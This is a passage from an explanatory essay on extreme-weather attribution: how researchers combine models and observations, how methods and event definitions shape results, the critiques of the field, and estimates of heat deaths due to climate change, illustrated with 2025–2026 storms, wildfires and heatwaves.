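A model may pass these tests and still be too wet or too warm. In that case, the researchers match the event's rarity rather than its size. During the 2017 floods in Bangladesh, rain over the Brahmaputra basin averaged 14.2 mm a day for ten days. The researchers estimated from observations that this happens about once in 11 years. In one model, the once-in-11-years average was 16.9 mm a day, so they used that as the model's threshold.

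Some modelling centres have run paired experiments with and without human emissions, so the team can estimate probabilities by counting how often the event occurs in each. A very large set of such simulations for the December 2015 floods in northern England and Scotland showed that rain now expected once in five years would have come about once in ten years without climate change. Other models simulate the whole period since the nineteenth century, and the team fits the same moving curve to their output as to the observations.

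### Combining models and observations

By this stage each dataset and each model has its own PR and change in intensity, with its own margin of error. Otto and her co-authors combine the observations first. They use the logarithm of the PR, whose errors are more symmetrical. All the datasets record the same history, so averaging several of them does nothing to reduce the chance that the weather of those decades happened to be unusual. The variance of the combined observations is therefore

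σ²obs = σ²nat + σ²rep

where σ²nat is the average of the variances from bootstrapping and σ²rep measures how far the datasets' best estimates differ from each other.

Each model simulates its own random weather, so averaging the models' estimates cancels some of the chance variation between them. More precise estimates get more weight in the average. If the models differ by more than chance can explain, Otto and colleagues widen every model's margin of error until the margins account for the differences.

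Finally they average the two results, again giving more weight to the more precise one:

μsynth = (wobs μobs + wmod μmod) / (wobs + wmod), where w = 1/σ²

Suppose observations show rain becoming 30% heavier, with a standard error of 12 percentage points, and models show 8%, with a standard error of 4. The models get nine times as much weight, so the combined estimate is about 10%, compared with 19% for a plain average.

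The weighted average has a narrower range than the unweighted one, but that range can be too narrow, because models that agree may still share a flaw. Otto and her co-authors therefore calculate both and use judgement to choose between them. They mostly prefer the weighted average because the unweighted one often has such a wide range that the result is not statistically significant, and they worry that missing a real effect would create a false sense of security.

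When the gap between models and observations is much larger than their combined margins of error, the team does not average them. This happened with Storm Friederike, which struck northern Europe in January 2018. Observations showed a strong decline in storminess over land, but the models did not, probably because they left out the increasing roughness of the land surface. In such cases, Philip and her co-authors advise making either no attribution statement or one about only part of the trend.

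In other cases the models and observations agree on the direction of a trend but not its size. For a 2023 heatwave in Madagascar, they differed by orders of magnitude, and some estimates were infinite. Otto and her co-authors had to replace the infinities with finite numbers before averaging. One method gave a best estimate of 4,920 (range 860 to 30,000), and another gave 3,660 (range 906 to 199,000). They had high confidence that the trend was strong but little confidence in the exact number, so they reported only the lower bound.

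Researchers also consider evidence that the calculation leaves out, such as the quality of the weather records, basic physics, earlier research and projections for a warmer future. After the 2022 floods in Pakistan, estimates of past change in the heaviest rain were very uncertain. For rain over five days, physics and future projections both indicated an increase, so the team drew a strong conclusion. For rain over 60 days, it could not rely on that evidence and had only the published literature for support.

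### Vulnerability and the public statement

While the statisticians work, others on the team investigate why the weather did so much harm. In a study of the 2014–2015 drought in São Paulo, the team found no trend in rainfall. Demand for water had outgrown the supply because the population had grown and each person was using more.

In the early years, teams often improvised this part of a study from news reports and whatever literature they could find. Singh and colleagues describe a more regular procedure that dates from 2023. The team scans news reports and government websites, then recruits local experts, usually two to eight. They work from a list of questions prepared for each type of hazard, on topics such as housing, health, early warnings and insurance. Reviewers who know the region or the subject check the draft. To estimate how many people were exposed to the event, the team adds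 up the population inside the study area.

The method depends heavily on what others have written. Singh and her co-authors warn that news reports concentrate on what went wrong and may miss measures that saved lives. When the group studied floods in eastern Mexico in 2025, its first scan mostly turned up urban areas, while local disaster experts gave equal weight to rural Indigenous communities that the press had covered less. The resulting account is largely qualitative, and WWA does not calculate what share of the deaths or damage was due to climate change.

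The last step is the announcement. Philip and her co-authors recommend a scientific report detailed enough for others to repeat the work, and, depending on the audience, a short summary, a page for policymakers and a press release. They advise preparing templates for four possible results:

- Climate change made the event more likely. Extreme rain like that in Louisiana in August 2016 had become 2.8 times as likely, with a range of 1.7 to 3.8.
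- Climate change made it less likely. A cold winter like Peru's in 2013 had become 4 to 50 times rarer.
- Climate change did not alter its frequency. For the 2015 Ethiopian drought the PR could have been anything from 0.3 to 5, so the researchers did not attribute it to climate change but could rule out larger effects.
- Nobody can tell with current tools. Observations showed that Mediterranean heat like that of August 2017 was at least five times as likely as in 1950, but the models could not reproduce such heat well enough to attribute the change.

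The Ethiopian example fits its category poorly because its range is wide enough to include a large change in either direction. Finding no effect is easy to confuse with being unable to tell whether there was one, and a reporter would need to see the range to know which applied.

### The storms of early 2026

World Weather Attribution's study of the Iberian and Moroccan storms, *Increasingly severe rainstorms put people and structures built on floodplains at risk*, defined the event as the wettest single day between October and March. It examined two regions with different climates. The northern region covered northern Portugal and north-west Spain, and the southern region covered southern Portugal, south-west Spain and northern Morocco.

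Averaging rainfall over large regions made it look less exceptional than it was for many residents. Down To Earth's *What led to extreme rain that deluged the Western Mediterranean* (2026) reports that the Spanish village of Grazalema received 581 mm in 24 hours. The return period was well over 100 years in some places but much shorter for the regions as a whole.

| | Southern region | Northern region |
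|---|---|---|
| Return period of the wettest day | About 40 years | About 5 years |
| Increase in observed rainfall intensity | About 36% | About 29% |
| Trend in climate models | Does not reproduce the observed trend | Weaker than observed |
| Combined estimate | None | About 11% |
| Extra rain linked to the North Atlantic Oscillation | About 5% | About 2% |

The figures of 36% and 29% come from the moving curve fitted to rainfall records since 1950, and describe how extreme rain has changed as the world has warmed. Only the 11% for the northern region combines observations with models. The researchers gave no combined estimate for the southern region, where Morocco's 43 deaths occurred. *Study Finds Extreme Rainfall in Northern Morocco Up 36% Since 1950* (Moho Amer, 2026) gives a range of 23 to 49% for the observed increase there, compared with a climate 1.3°C cooler. That range does not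 show how much of the increase was due to human emissions.

Air can hold 7% more water vapour per degree of warming, so 1.3°C would make heavy rain about 9% heavier if nothing else changed. The combined estimate for the north is close to that, but the observed increase in the south is about four times as large. Chance, or changes in weather patterns that the models miss, may explain some of the gap.

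The team investigated two such possibilities. The North Atlantic Oscillation, a natural see-saw in air pressure that steers winter storms, accounted for only a few per cent of the rain. The researchers also compared the pressure map of 4 February with similar maps from the past. The earlier patterns were weaker and showed no apparent trend. The atmosphere in 2026 stood out for being less stable and holding a great deal of moisture.

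World Weather Attribution (WWA) described all the lines of evidence as highly uncertain, especially in the south, but concluded that they pointed to heavier extreme rain. Under the 2020 protocol, disagreement like that in the south could have prevented any attribution statement. The later method lets researchers use physics to support a conclusion about the direction of a change when they cannot give its size, and WWA did roughly that. Friederike Otto, who leads WWA, told reporters that the group was confident climate change makes such downpours more severe, whether judged by the 11% or by the "much higher trends we see on the ground". AFP first reported that climate change had intensified the rain, then gave an increase of about one third since pre-industrial times. Readers could easily have taken that figure as the amount due to emissions.

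The review of vulnerability was more definite. Early warnings and evacuations in all three countries had kept the death toll down. Tourist development had spread onto floodplains, and some of the Moroccans at risk lived in informal settlements with poor housing. Earlier storms had also saturated the soil, which made the later floods worse, and a definition based on a single day cannot capture that effect. Down To Earth mentions that the researchers also examined rainfall over 90 days, but the published percentages refer to single days.

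### Where the time is saved

The team uses simulations that modelling centres have already run, often for other purposes, because nobody could build and run a new set of climate models in nine days. It also applies the same fitting software each time. Weather services update their observations within days. WWA keeps a list of experts around the world and explains the process to some of them before a disaster happens.

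Most peer review also happens before the event. Journals have already reviewed the method, and the team applies it to new data without waiting for a review of each study. According to World Weather Attribution's *Methods*, the group later published 26 of its more than 100 rapid studies in peer-reviewed journals. Philip and her co-authors point out that journals may reject a study that uses familiar tools because too little of it is new. They still recommend full review when the method is new or the result is likely to be disputed.

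The group can work even faster by leaving out steps. In late July 2026, while wildfires were burning around Bordeaux and west of Madrid, World Weather Attribution published what it called a "super rapid" analysis, *Climate change increases likelihood of compounding drivers of severe wildfire conditions* (2026), which used only observations. The researchers measured fire weather with the Daily Severity Rating, an index based on heat, humidity, wind and the dryness of vegetation that reflects how hard a fire would be to put out. They took the worst seven days of each summer and fitted a GEV curve that shifts with global temperature.

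| | South-west France | Central Spain |
|---|---|---|
| Return period in 2026 | 22 years (10 to 68) | 6 years (3 to 24) |
| Change in intensity since pre-industrial times | +46% (24 to 93%) | +42% (22 to 73%) |
| Probability ratio | 7 (2 to infinity) | 780 (22 to infinity) |

The change in intensity was almost the same in both regions, but the best estimate of the probability ratio was about a hundred times as large in Spain. The value observed in Spain was much closer to the upper limit of the curve fitted for the cooler climate. Near that limit, the event's probability in the cooler climate (P0) is tiny and very unstable. The researchers sensibly reported that the event had become "at least 20 times more likely" in Spain and at least twice as likely in France. One drawback, which Philip and her co-authors had noticed in 2020, is that most popular accounts drop the words "at least".

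Without models, the analysis could not separate warming from other causes of the trend, as a full study would. The team relied partly on its own earlier research, which had found that climate change was worsening fire weather in the same parts of Europe. The worst week of fire weather in south-west France ended on 12 July, ten days before the fires began, though the fire weather index was high again when they started. Worse fire weather also does not always lead to more fire. The area burned in Mediterranean Europe fell by about 66% between 1985 and 2011 even as conditions grew more dangerous, a decline the researchers attributed to better prevention and firefighting.

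### Automated and conditional methods

Climate Central, an American non-profit organisation of scientists and journalists, launched the Climate Shift Index in 2022. It scores each day's temperature at places all over the world, so nobody has to select which events to study. A computer uses past observations and existing climate models to compare how common that temperature is in today's climate with how common it would be without human-caused warming. Scores run from −5 to 5. A score of 2 means that climate change has made the temperature at least twice as likely, a score of 5 means at least five times as likely, and a negative score means less likely. Because the index can use weather forecasts, a broadcaster can report the score before a hot day arrives.

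The daily score avoids the bias that comes from studying only disasters, and it doesn't require anyone to choose an area or duration after seeing the damage. But it covers only temperature, the easiest variable to attribute, and a high score does not mean the heat is dangerous. In the tropics, where temperatures vary little from day to day, a small amount of warming can make an unremarkable day five times as likely. A WWA study starts from harm to people and examines the weather behind it, while the index scores the weather whether or not it has harmed anyone.

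ClimaMeter, a project run by climate scientists in France, starts from the air pressure pattern that produced the event. The researchers search several decades of weather data for days with a similar pattern, known as analogues, and compare the earlier ones with the more recent ones. If recent storms with this pattern brought more rain than earlier ones, the difference is a sign of how the climate has changed. The researchers also check whether natural ocean cycles could explain the difference. An analysis takes a few days and needs no new climate simulations.

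This analogue method is close to a storyline approach because it largely takes the weather pattern as given. It can suggest how much wetter or hotter such a pattern has become, which suits a storm better than a simple rainfall trend. But very unusual patterns have few good analogues. The WWA team ran into this problem with the pressure map of 4 February 2026, which it compared with weaker patterns from the past. A difference between two periods also does not by itself prove that greenhouse gases caused it.

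Public weather services have moved more slowly. Copernicus, the European Union's Earth observation programme, partly funded the 2020 protocol. Philip and her co-authors intended it as a starting point for a routine public service, and they described a prototype website at the UK's Met Office that used a single model to automate part of the work. Canada's environment department began a pilot system for heatwaves in 2024, and Otto and colleagues noted the same year that weather services around the world were starting to adopt attribution.

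Researchers using different methods can now produce several different numbers for one disaster within a week. Thompson, Ermis and Athanase (2026), in *The need for multi-method extreme event attribution*, argue that researchers should combine the results of different methods and define exactly which question each one answers. A Climate Shift Index of 5 for one afternoon, a PR of 5 for a week of heat across a country and a 5% increase in rain under a given pressure pattern answer three different questions, but a newspaper could report any of them under the same headline.

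## Where the result depends on the analyst's choices

Two careful teams can study the same disaster and publish different probability ratios. Each has to decide what counts as the event, which data and models to trust, and whether the disaster is worth studying. Critics of event attribution mostly object to these decisions and to publishing before peer review, though a few reject the method entirely.

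### Defining the event

Suppose a country has had a hot summer in a climate that emissions have warmed by 1.2°C. An analyst could define the event in any of the four ways below. The figures are invented, with temperatures assumed to follow a bell curve.

| Event | Spread between years (σ) | Threshold above today's average | Chance today | Chance without warming | PR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hottest day in one city | 2.0°C | 4.0°C | 2.3% | 0.47% | 5 |
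| Hottest day, national average | 1.5°C | 3.0°C | 2.3% | 0.26% | 9 |
| Whole summer, national average | 0.8°C | 1.6°C | 2.3% | 0.023% | 98 |
| Hottest day, national average, lower threshold | 1.5°C | 1.5°C | 16% | 3.6% | 4 |

The first three events each have about a 1-in-44 chance of happening in a given year today, and the warming is 1.2°C in every row. But averaging over a larger area or a longer period reduces the ordinary differences between years. The warming is then larger relative to those differences, and the PR rises from 5 to 98. Halving the threshold for the national hottest day lowers the PR from 9 to 4. All four ratios are correct, and a press officer could use any of them to describe the same summer.

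WWA's researchers admit in *Pathways and pitfalls in extreme event attribution* that defining the event was harder and mattered more than they had expected. Their rule is to keep the definition close to the harm the event caused. This narrows the choice, but several definitions may still fit equally well.

Researchers can also reuse someone else's definition. *Heatwave attribution based on reliable operational weather forecasts* took its area from an earlier study of the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave, so that readers could compare the two methods using the same definition. According to Eurasia Review's *Extreme Weather Events In Context Of Climate Change*, a 2016 National Academies committee thought objective criteria for choosing and defining events could reduce bias.

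Otto, Barnes and colleagues (2026), in *The added value of yet another attribution study*, drew on a decade of WWA's work and found that datasets often explain more of the variation in results than event definition does, particularly for temperature. Results also depend on the method. Wen Lele (2026), reporting for China Science Daily, describes a comparison of studies of the 2021 heatwave in which some methods put such an event at once in 1,000 years and others at about once in 50 years.

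*Overstating the effects of anthropogenic climate change?* (García-Portela and Maraun, 2023) warns that the way an analyst defines an event can mislead the public. A long European heatwave needs both high temperatures and blocking, in which a high-pressure system stays in place. Climate models consistently project hotter European summers, but their projections of blocking differ and tend towards less of it. When northern Europe had months of drought and repeated heat in 2018, WWA studied the hottest three days. Such days are certainly becoming more common, but long blocked summers may not be, and people who had just lived through one could easily take the result as a claim about the whole summer.

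García-Portela and Maraun make the same point about the dry summer of 2022, for which WWA used soil moisture. That seems a sensible measure of harm to crops, but hotter air dries the soil even if rainfall stays the same, so the result does not show that dry spells have become longer.

### Which disasters get a study

WWA ignores the likely role of climate change when it chooses events, but its sample still can't represent all weather because it includes only disasters that happened. For example, a region might have ten deadly heatwaves and ten deadly cold spells in a decade without warming, but 20 heatwaves and five cold spells with it. Researchers who studied all 25 disasters would report that climate change made 20 of them, or 80%, more likely. Yet warming would have raised the total by only five, because it would also have prevented five cold spells.

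A 2025 critique of event attribution from the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, makes this objection, citing the climate scientist Patrick Brown. It also cites a finding that extreme cold declined faster between 1980 and 2018 than extreme heat grew. That finding is about temperatures, and a degree of heat and a degree of cold do not necessarily kill the same number of people. The objection is sound, but it does not undermine the ratio for any one event, which does not depend on what happened elsewhere. It applies to averaging the published ratios and treating the result as a trend. To measure a trend, researchers need every year of the record, including years without extreme events.

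Public interest also influences which events WWA studies. According to *Pathways and pitfalls*, WWA sometimes studies smaller events closer to home, or weather records that affected few people, because many people are asking about them.

The group does publish results that show no clear effect of emissions. It found at most a small role for climate change in Madagascar's drought and none in São Paulo's. World Weather Attribution's *Flood impacts in Assam driven by high exposure and structural vulnerability* (2026) examined floods that had killed at least 99 people in the Indian state, and the rest of its title describes the rainfall trends as uncertain.

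How often this happens depends on the hazard. By 2021, WWA had found a trend in observed rainfall in only one of its drought studies, and that trend was of borderline significance. Carbon Brief's 2024 map of published studies classed about three quarters of nearly 750 events and trends as more likely or more severe because of climate change. The remaining quarter or so includes inconclusive results and events that became milder or rarer.

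### Rain, wind and drought

Some climate models cannot produce the event. When WWA studied the rain that flooded the Indian city of Chennai in December 2015, it found models in which extreme rainfall had an unrealistic upper limit. Such a model gives the event a probability of zero with or without emissions.

Droughts are hard to analyse statistically because they last for months or years, so even a long record contains few independent examples. They also tend to do harm only when rainfall is far below average, and a shortfall that large is usually much bigger than any trend. For heat, models can underestimate the trend. In north-western Europe, heatwaves have increased much faster than the models simulate, so WWA gives only a lower bound on climate change's influence.

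The researchers reply that they test each model, discard those that fail and make no attribution statement when the rest disagree too much with observations. García-Portela and Maraun doubt that this is enough. The tests check whether a model reproduces extremes in the present climate, but a model that passes may still simulate *changes* in them incorrectly. WWA requires at least two suitable models, but models can disagree even about whether heavy rain will increase in a region. Suppose ten models are equally believable, and five show an increase and five a decrease. If two picked at random pass the tests, there is a 4/9 chance that they agree on the direction of change, and the analyst would then not see that the full set is evenly split.

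That criticism is fair, but it applies least to heat, where nearly all models agree on the direction of the effect. Weak data can also hide a real effect. The National Academies' *The Science of Extreme Event Attribution* (2026) warns that missing weather records and limited models reduce confidence in results for much of the Global South. Some ethicists quoted in the Cato article call this a "data injustice", because a method that needs long records will detect less climate influence in countries that could not afford to keep them.

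### Publishing before peer review

Rapid studies reach reporters before independent scientists have reviewed them. World Weather Attribution (WWA) replies that journals have already reviewed its method. According to WWA (2024), all of its earliest rapid studies, including those on heavy rain in Britain and drought in Ethiopia, also passed peer review after publication. As the group began to work faster, most of its studies no longer went through full review.

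The best evidence that the results hold up comes from a critic, who says in the Cato article that they know of no WWA report that changed substantially after review. But the studies WWA sends to journals may not be typical of the rest.

The article's example of a rapid result that did not hold up comes from a different team. In September 2018, before Hurricane Florence reached the United States, researchers used a forecast model to estimate that climate change would increase its heaviest rainfall by more than 50%. In their peer-reviewed paper, published in January 2020, they put the increase at about 5%. News outlets had covered the first estimate more than a year earlier. Attributing a storm before it arrives is harder than a normal rapid study, but the episode shows how large an error can get into the news.

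Peer review would not remove every disagreement. Two peer-reviewed papers on the Russian heatwave of 2010 seemed to contradict each other because they addressed different questions. In its 2026 assessment, the National Academies committee recommended that groups producing routine rapid studies submit to periodic peer review, but it did not ask for every study to be reviewed before release. It also recommended that researchers apply more than one method to the same event. Auditing a sample of studies would cause little delay and would show whether the Florence case was unusual.

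### The storyline approach

Kevin Trenberth, John Fasullo and Theodore Shepherd argued in 2015 that the usual question is the wrong one for storms, because climate models simulate some effects of warming much better than others. The models are fairly reliable on thermodynamic effects, such as warmer seas and moister air, but poor at predicting dynamic changes, meaning changes in the winds and pressure systems that determine where a storm forms and how long it stays. A probabilistic study needs both, so its results for storms are often inconclusive.

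In the storyline approach, researchers take the observed weather pattern as given and reproduce the event in a model, keeping the large-scale winds and pressure close to what happened. They then run the model again without the heat and moisture that human emissions have added, and compare the two runs. The Cato article gives the example of Hurricane Ian, which struck Florida in 2022. Researchers changed the sea temperature and humidity in the model and found that warming had made the storm's rainfall 18% heavier. Shepherd compared the method to an accident investigation, in which the investigator asks what each of several failures contributed, given the others.

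A simple equation shows what the method leaves out. Let C be the weather pattern and E an extreme that occurs only under that pattern. Then

PR = [P1(C) / P0(C)] × [P1(E given C) / P0(E given C)]

The first factor is the change in how often the pattern occurs, and the second is the change in how often the pattern produces the extreme. A storyline study leaves out the first factor and examines only what happens within the pattern, usually as a change in intensity.

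Changes in atmospheric circulation can matter a lot. García-Portela and Maraun describe a study of the 2013 floods in Germany. Warmer, moister air alone should have turned a once-in-200-years rainfall into a once-in-120-years one, making it 1.67 times as likely. But when the researchers simulated the overall risk, they found no change. If both results are right, changes in circulation must have multiplied the probability by about 0.6. A storyline study would have correctly reported heavier rain, but a reader could have wrongly inferred that such floods were becoming more common.

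The storyline approach gives a firmer answer about one storm but little information about how often to expect another. An engineer deciding how high to build a flood wall needs that frequency, but someone who wants to know why the water got so high may learn more from the storyline.

### False alarms and missed influences

Peter Stott, Myles Allen and others who work on probabilities objected that a method limited to heat and moisture will nearly always find a human influence, and so could overstate it. One of their worries was that governments would spend money protecting places that did not need it.

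García-Portela and Maraun reply that fixing the circulation can produce errors in either direction. In the German case the changing winds apparently offset the extra moisture, but in other cases they have made the rain worse, so a storyline study would understate the human contribution. They also note that many probabilistic researchers propose attributing damage to climate change only when FAR exceeds 0.5, which would exclude an event that emissions had made 99% more likely. García-Portela and Maraun do not claim to know which way storyline studies err on average, so their reply shows only that the method does not have to overstate the human contribution.

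This dispute is partly about which mistake is worse, a false alarm or a missed effect. Scientists normally start from a null hypothesis of no effect and reject it only if the data would be very unlikely were it true. This keeps false alarms rare but misses many real effects. Suppose warming has made extreme rain 20% heavier in some region, and the standard error of the estimate is 15 percentage points. A test at the usual 95% level would miss the effect nearly three times in four.

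In 2011, Trenberth proposed that scientists reverse the burden of proof. He argued that because emissions have already changed the whole climate, researchers should assume they influenced an event and try to disprove it. Elisabeth Lloyd and Naomi Oreskes defended the storyline approach on similar grounds in 2018. They wrote that under the usual conventions, scientists nearly always tell the public that an event is unrelated to climate change or that nobody can say, which people who already discount distant dangers find easy to accept. In 2020, they and Eric Winsberg argued that any choice of method involves values.

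The Cato article agrees that choosing between the two errors is a matter of values, and it does not object to changing the convention openly. It objects that Trenberth's reasons include the effect of cautious statements on public opinion and policy. This objection is reasonable, since a scientist who lowers the standard of evidence because the public is not worried enough gives the public less reason to trust the result. But the usual standard can also mislead people when a study that had little chance of detecting an effect reports only "no significant effect". Publishing the full range of estimates would help with both problems, if reporters used it.

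WWA expressed high confidence that climate change had made the Los Angeles fires of January 2025 more likely, although, as the Cato article notes, none of its main estimates was statistically significant. The researchers relied on most of the evidence pointing the same way, which can work in principle. If three independent estimates each have a 10% chance of arising by luck, the chance of a combined result that strong is a little over 1%. But estimates based on overlapping weather records are not independent, so the true figure would be higher. The evidence supports the claim that climate change probably made the fires more likely better than it supports any particular estimate of how much.

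### Critics who reject the exercise

Pielke objects to both storyline and probabilistic studies because the atmosphere is chaotic. A small disturbance changes the weather everywhere within a couple of weeks, so without human emissions Hurricane Dorian would not have formed in 2019, though another storm might have. He therefore rejects a study that found climate change had increased the likelihood of Dorian's extreme three-hour rainfall by 8 to 18%. In his view, the researchers tested how a model storm responds to cooler water, which may be interesting but is no evidence of what caused the real one.

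Pielke is right that the same storm would not have formed. *Towards reliable extreme weather and climate event attribution* similarly notes that the exact probability of any single event is practically zero, so researchers have to study classes of events. But Pielke also uses this objection against storylines, and there it would rule out sound causal reasoning in other fields too. If a speeding driver had left home a minute later, there would have been no crash, yet investigators can still work out how much the speed added to the force of the impact.

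Pielke also argues that climate change cannot cause extreme weather, just as a change in a baseball player's batting average cannot cause a home run, because climate and batting averages are both only statistics. This is a good argument against loose wording, but the physical causes are the added greenhouse gases and the heat they trap, and those do affect storms. His claim that litigation is the field's only motive is harder to accept, because a 2014 review cited in the Cato article also lists scientific curiosity, help with adaptation and frustration that climate change is so hard to see.

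The Cato article makes a better argument from the IPCC's own reports. The panel's latest assessment firmly attributes changes in extreme heat and cold to human influence. But according to the article, it attributes increases in extreme rainfall to human influence in only two regions, northern Europe and central North America, and the panel does not expect the signal in heavy rain to stand out from natural variation until after 2050, even with very high emissions. Anyone who read only the headlines about attribution would expect much stronger evidence. The article also concedes that a trend may exist before anyone can detect it. WWA's rainfall studies have wide margins of error because they rely on the same noisy records as the IPCC.

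In July 2025 the US Department of Energy published a climate report by five scientists, including Judith Curry, who had already criticised event attribution. The report argued that natural variability, limited data and deficient models make extreme events hard to attribute. More than 85 climate scientists, organised by Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp, responded with a review that called it biased and unfit for making policy. The difficulties listed in the Energy Department report are real, and the National Academies committee lists most of them too. But the committee concluded that researchers can overcome them for some kinds of event and have become better at doing so since 2016.

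Wen reports that Republican members of Congress had questioned whether some members of the committee behind that assessment had conflicts of interest because of their links to climate advocacy groups. The committee's chair, James Hurrell, replied that the report reflected a consensus of the whole committee. *The National Academy of Sciences endorses the impossible* (2026), a commentary in the Washington Examiner, called the assessment's conclusion "balderdash" and quoted the Academies' 2016 statement that definitive attribution of a specific event is generally not possible. Pielke quotes the full sentence, which says it is not possible "in a deterministic manner", so it still allows an estimate of the odds.

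### From heatwaves to a falling mountain

VX News' *National Academies of Science, Engineering, and Medicine Attributes Extreme Weather* (2026) describes a chart in the 2026 report that plots the committee's confidence in attributing specific events against scientists' general understanding of how climate change affects that type of event. Extreme heat ranks first on both measures, followed by extreme cold and heavy rain over large areas. Droughts, tropical cyclones and wildfires are in the middle. Snow, ice and mid-latitude winter storms rank lower, and severe thunderstorms are at the bottom. For every type, confidence about single events lags behind general understanding, so scientists may have good reason to expect more of a hazard and still be unable to say much about a recent event.

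Some of the rankings depend on how the hazard is described. Hurrell told Inside Climate News that confidence was high for the intensity of tropical storms and for dangerous wildfire weather. Wildfires themselves are harder to attribute, because people start them, fight them and manage the land that burns.

A disaster in the Himalaya on 26 August 2026 fits none of these categories. Keating, McSweeney and colleagues (2026) report in Carbon Brief's *What can – and cannot – be said about global warming's role* that a mass of rock, with a glacier on top, broke off a mountain in Nepal at about 5,200 metres and fell to the valley floor more than two kilometres below. Debris briefly dammed the river. When the dam burst, the flood killed more than 1,300 people in Nepal and Tibet.

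The first reports blamed a collapsing glacier, but satellite images later showed that the rock beneath had given way. This did not rule out a role for warming, although some climate sceptics claimed it did. Permafrost helps to hold mountain rock together, and researchers had measured it thawing at that height for years. The glacier had also retreated about 450 metres between 1990 and 2020, which may have removed support from the slope. The days before the collapse were the hottest August days on record at the site. Robert Rohde of Berkeley Earth, which analyses temperature records, said it would be "a hell of a coincidence" if warming were not partly to blame.

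It probably wasn't a coincidence, but two weeks after the flood nobody had produced an attribution study. To calculate a PR, researchers would need to know how often such slopes fail now and how often they would fail in a cooler climate. They have no long record of collapses in high mountains and no standard model of them. Slopes in the region were also failing long before people changed the climate. Researchers who studied a similar avalanche at Chamoli, India, in 2021 said they could not attribute that individual disaster to climate change, though they thought warming was probably linked to a possible increase in unstable slopes.

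The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather doubts that a definitive attribution of the 2026 collapse will ever be possible. Jakob Steiner, a geoscientist who has helped monitor the region's permafrost, thinks researchers could attribute some of the contributing factors separately, such as the glacier's retreat. There is a precedent in Peru. Skeptical Science's *What we can and cannot say about climate change* reports that a formal study found it "virtually certain" that the retreat of a glacier above the city of Huaraz was outside the range of natural variation.

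## From odds to deaths and named emitters

A probability ratio (PR) contains no information about who was harmed or who was responsible, which Galtung and Ruge's list suggests is a handicap in the news. Researchers have since extended attribution to cover both. They estimate how many deaths or how much damage the warming caused (impact attribution) and trace the warming to particular emitters (source attribution).

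### How researchers estimate heat deaths

Many people who die in a heatwave die of heart disease or another illness that the heat has made worse, so nobody can pick out the heat deaths one by one. Instead, epidemiologists compare daily deaths with daily temperatures over many years and fit a curve for each city. The risk of death is lowest at the minimum mortality temperature and rises as days get hotter. Researchers use the curve to estimate deaths at the temperatures people experienced and at the lower temperatures of the counterfactual climate, and attribute the difference to climate change.

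In an imaginary city, 100 people die on a day at 24°C, the safest temperature, and each degree above that adds 2% to deaths. Warming has made the city's summers 3°C hotter. The table shows three possible ten-day hot spells.

| Temperature | Heat deaths | Temperature without warming | Heat deaths without warming | Deaths due to warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34°C | 200 | 31°C | 140 | 60 (30%) |
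| 28°C | 80 | 25°C | 20 | 60 (75%) |
| 26°C | 40 | 23°C | 0 | 40 (100%) |

The mildest spell kills the fewest people, but warming accounts for all of its heat deaths, because without warming the temperature would not have passed 24°C. A high percentage can therefore go with a low death toll. (Real curves often steepen at high temperatures, which would raise the share in the first row.)

According to Imperial College London, about 260 people died from the heat in London during the heatwave of late June and early July 2025, and about 170 of those deaths were due to climate change. The heat would have killed about 90 people without climate change, so climate change roughly tripled the death toll.

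### Paris and London in 2003

The first researchers to carry event attribution through to deaths went back to the summer of 2003. Mitchell, Heaviside and colleagues (2016), in *Attributing human mortality during extreme heat waves to anthropogenic climate change*, calculated the heat deaths M over the summer as

M = Σ Dᵢ(1 − e^(−bΔTᵢ))

where Dᵢ is the number of deaths recorded on day i and ΔTᵢ is how far that day's apparent temperature, a measure of heat and humidity, exceeded a threshold of about 24°C. The coefficient b is the extra risk per degree, 2.44% in Paris and 1.54% in London. On a day ten degrees above the threshold, heat would account for about 22% of deaths in Paris and 14% in London. Over the summer this came to about 735 deaths in central Paris and 315 in Greater London.

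Mitchell and his co-authors then used volunteers' home computers to run about 2,000 simulations of 2003 with human influence on the climate and about 2,000 without it. They estimated how much human influence had raised the chance of a summer with at least that many heat deaths. The fraction of attributable risk (FAR) was 0.70 for Paris and 0.20 for London. They multiplied each city's heat deaths by its FAR and attributed 506 deaths in Paris and 64 in London to climate change. Uncertainty about the mortality curve alone would give a range of roughly 410 to 600 deaths for Paris.

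Multiplying deaths by FAR can attribute more deaths to warming than subtracting one death toll from another. If warming had made the 34°C spell in the imaginary city five times as likely, FAR would be 0.8, and this method would attribute 160 of the 200 deaths to warming instead of the 60 found by subtraction. The method assumes that nobody would have died of heat without the full heatwave, although a slightly cooler one would also have killed people. The figure of 506 may therefore be much higher than subtraction would have given.

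Mitchell and colleagues used a FAR of 0.20 for the London figure. But they also report that a summer as deadly as London's went from once in 7 to once in 2.5 years, which implies a FAR of about 0.64 and roughly 200 deaths. They do not explain why they used the lower value.

### Rapid estimates in 2025 and 2026

These results appeared thirteen years after the heatwave. In July 2025, the Grantham Institute (2025), a climate research centre at Imperial College London, and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine published findings within days or weeks of the heat. They estimated 2,300 heat deaths in 12 European cities from 23 June to 2 July and attributed about 1,500 of them to climate change. Milan had the most attributed deaths (317), followed by Barcelona (286) and Paris (235).

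The announcement said that the toll in "many European cities" was probably higher than in recent disasters such as the 2024 Valencia floods, which killed 224 people. Only those three cities had tolls above 224. The comparison also sets modelled deaths beside officially counted ones, though it gives readers a sense of scale that a PR cannot.

In September the same institutions extended the method to the whole summer. The Grantham Institute's *Summer heat deaths in 854 European cities more than tripled* (2025) covers cities with more than 50,000 inhabitants in the European Union and affiliated countries, home to about 30% of Europe's population. The researchers followed WWA's usual steps to estimate how much warming had raised each city's average temperature in June, July and August, then subtracted that amount from each day's temperature in the month. They estimated 24,404 heat deaths and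 attributed about 16,500 of them (68%) to climate change. People over 65 made up more than 80% of the total.

Rome had 835 attributed deaths out of 1,280. Stockholm had the highest share of any capital, 97%, but that was 30 deaths out of 31. Most of Stockholm's dangerous days would have been harmless without the extra warmth, as in the third row of the imaginary city's table.

The Grantham Institute report gives a 95% range of 15,013 to 17,864 attributed deaths. Two alternative calculations in the report gave totals outside that range.

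| Calculation | Deaths due to temperature | Deaths due to climate change |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 24,404 | About 16,500 (68%) |
| Using the observed warming trend without climate models | 24,404 | 18,825 (77%) |
| Including deaths on cool summer days | 28,742 | 11,827 (41%) |

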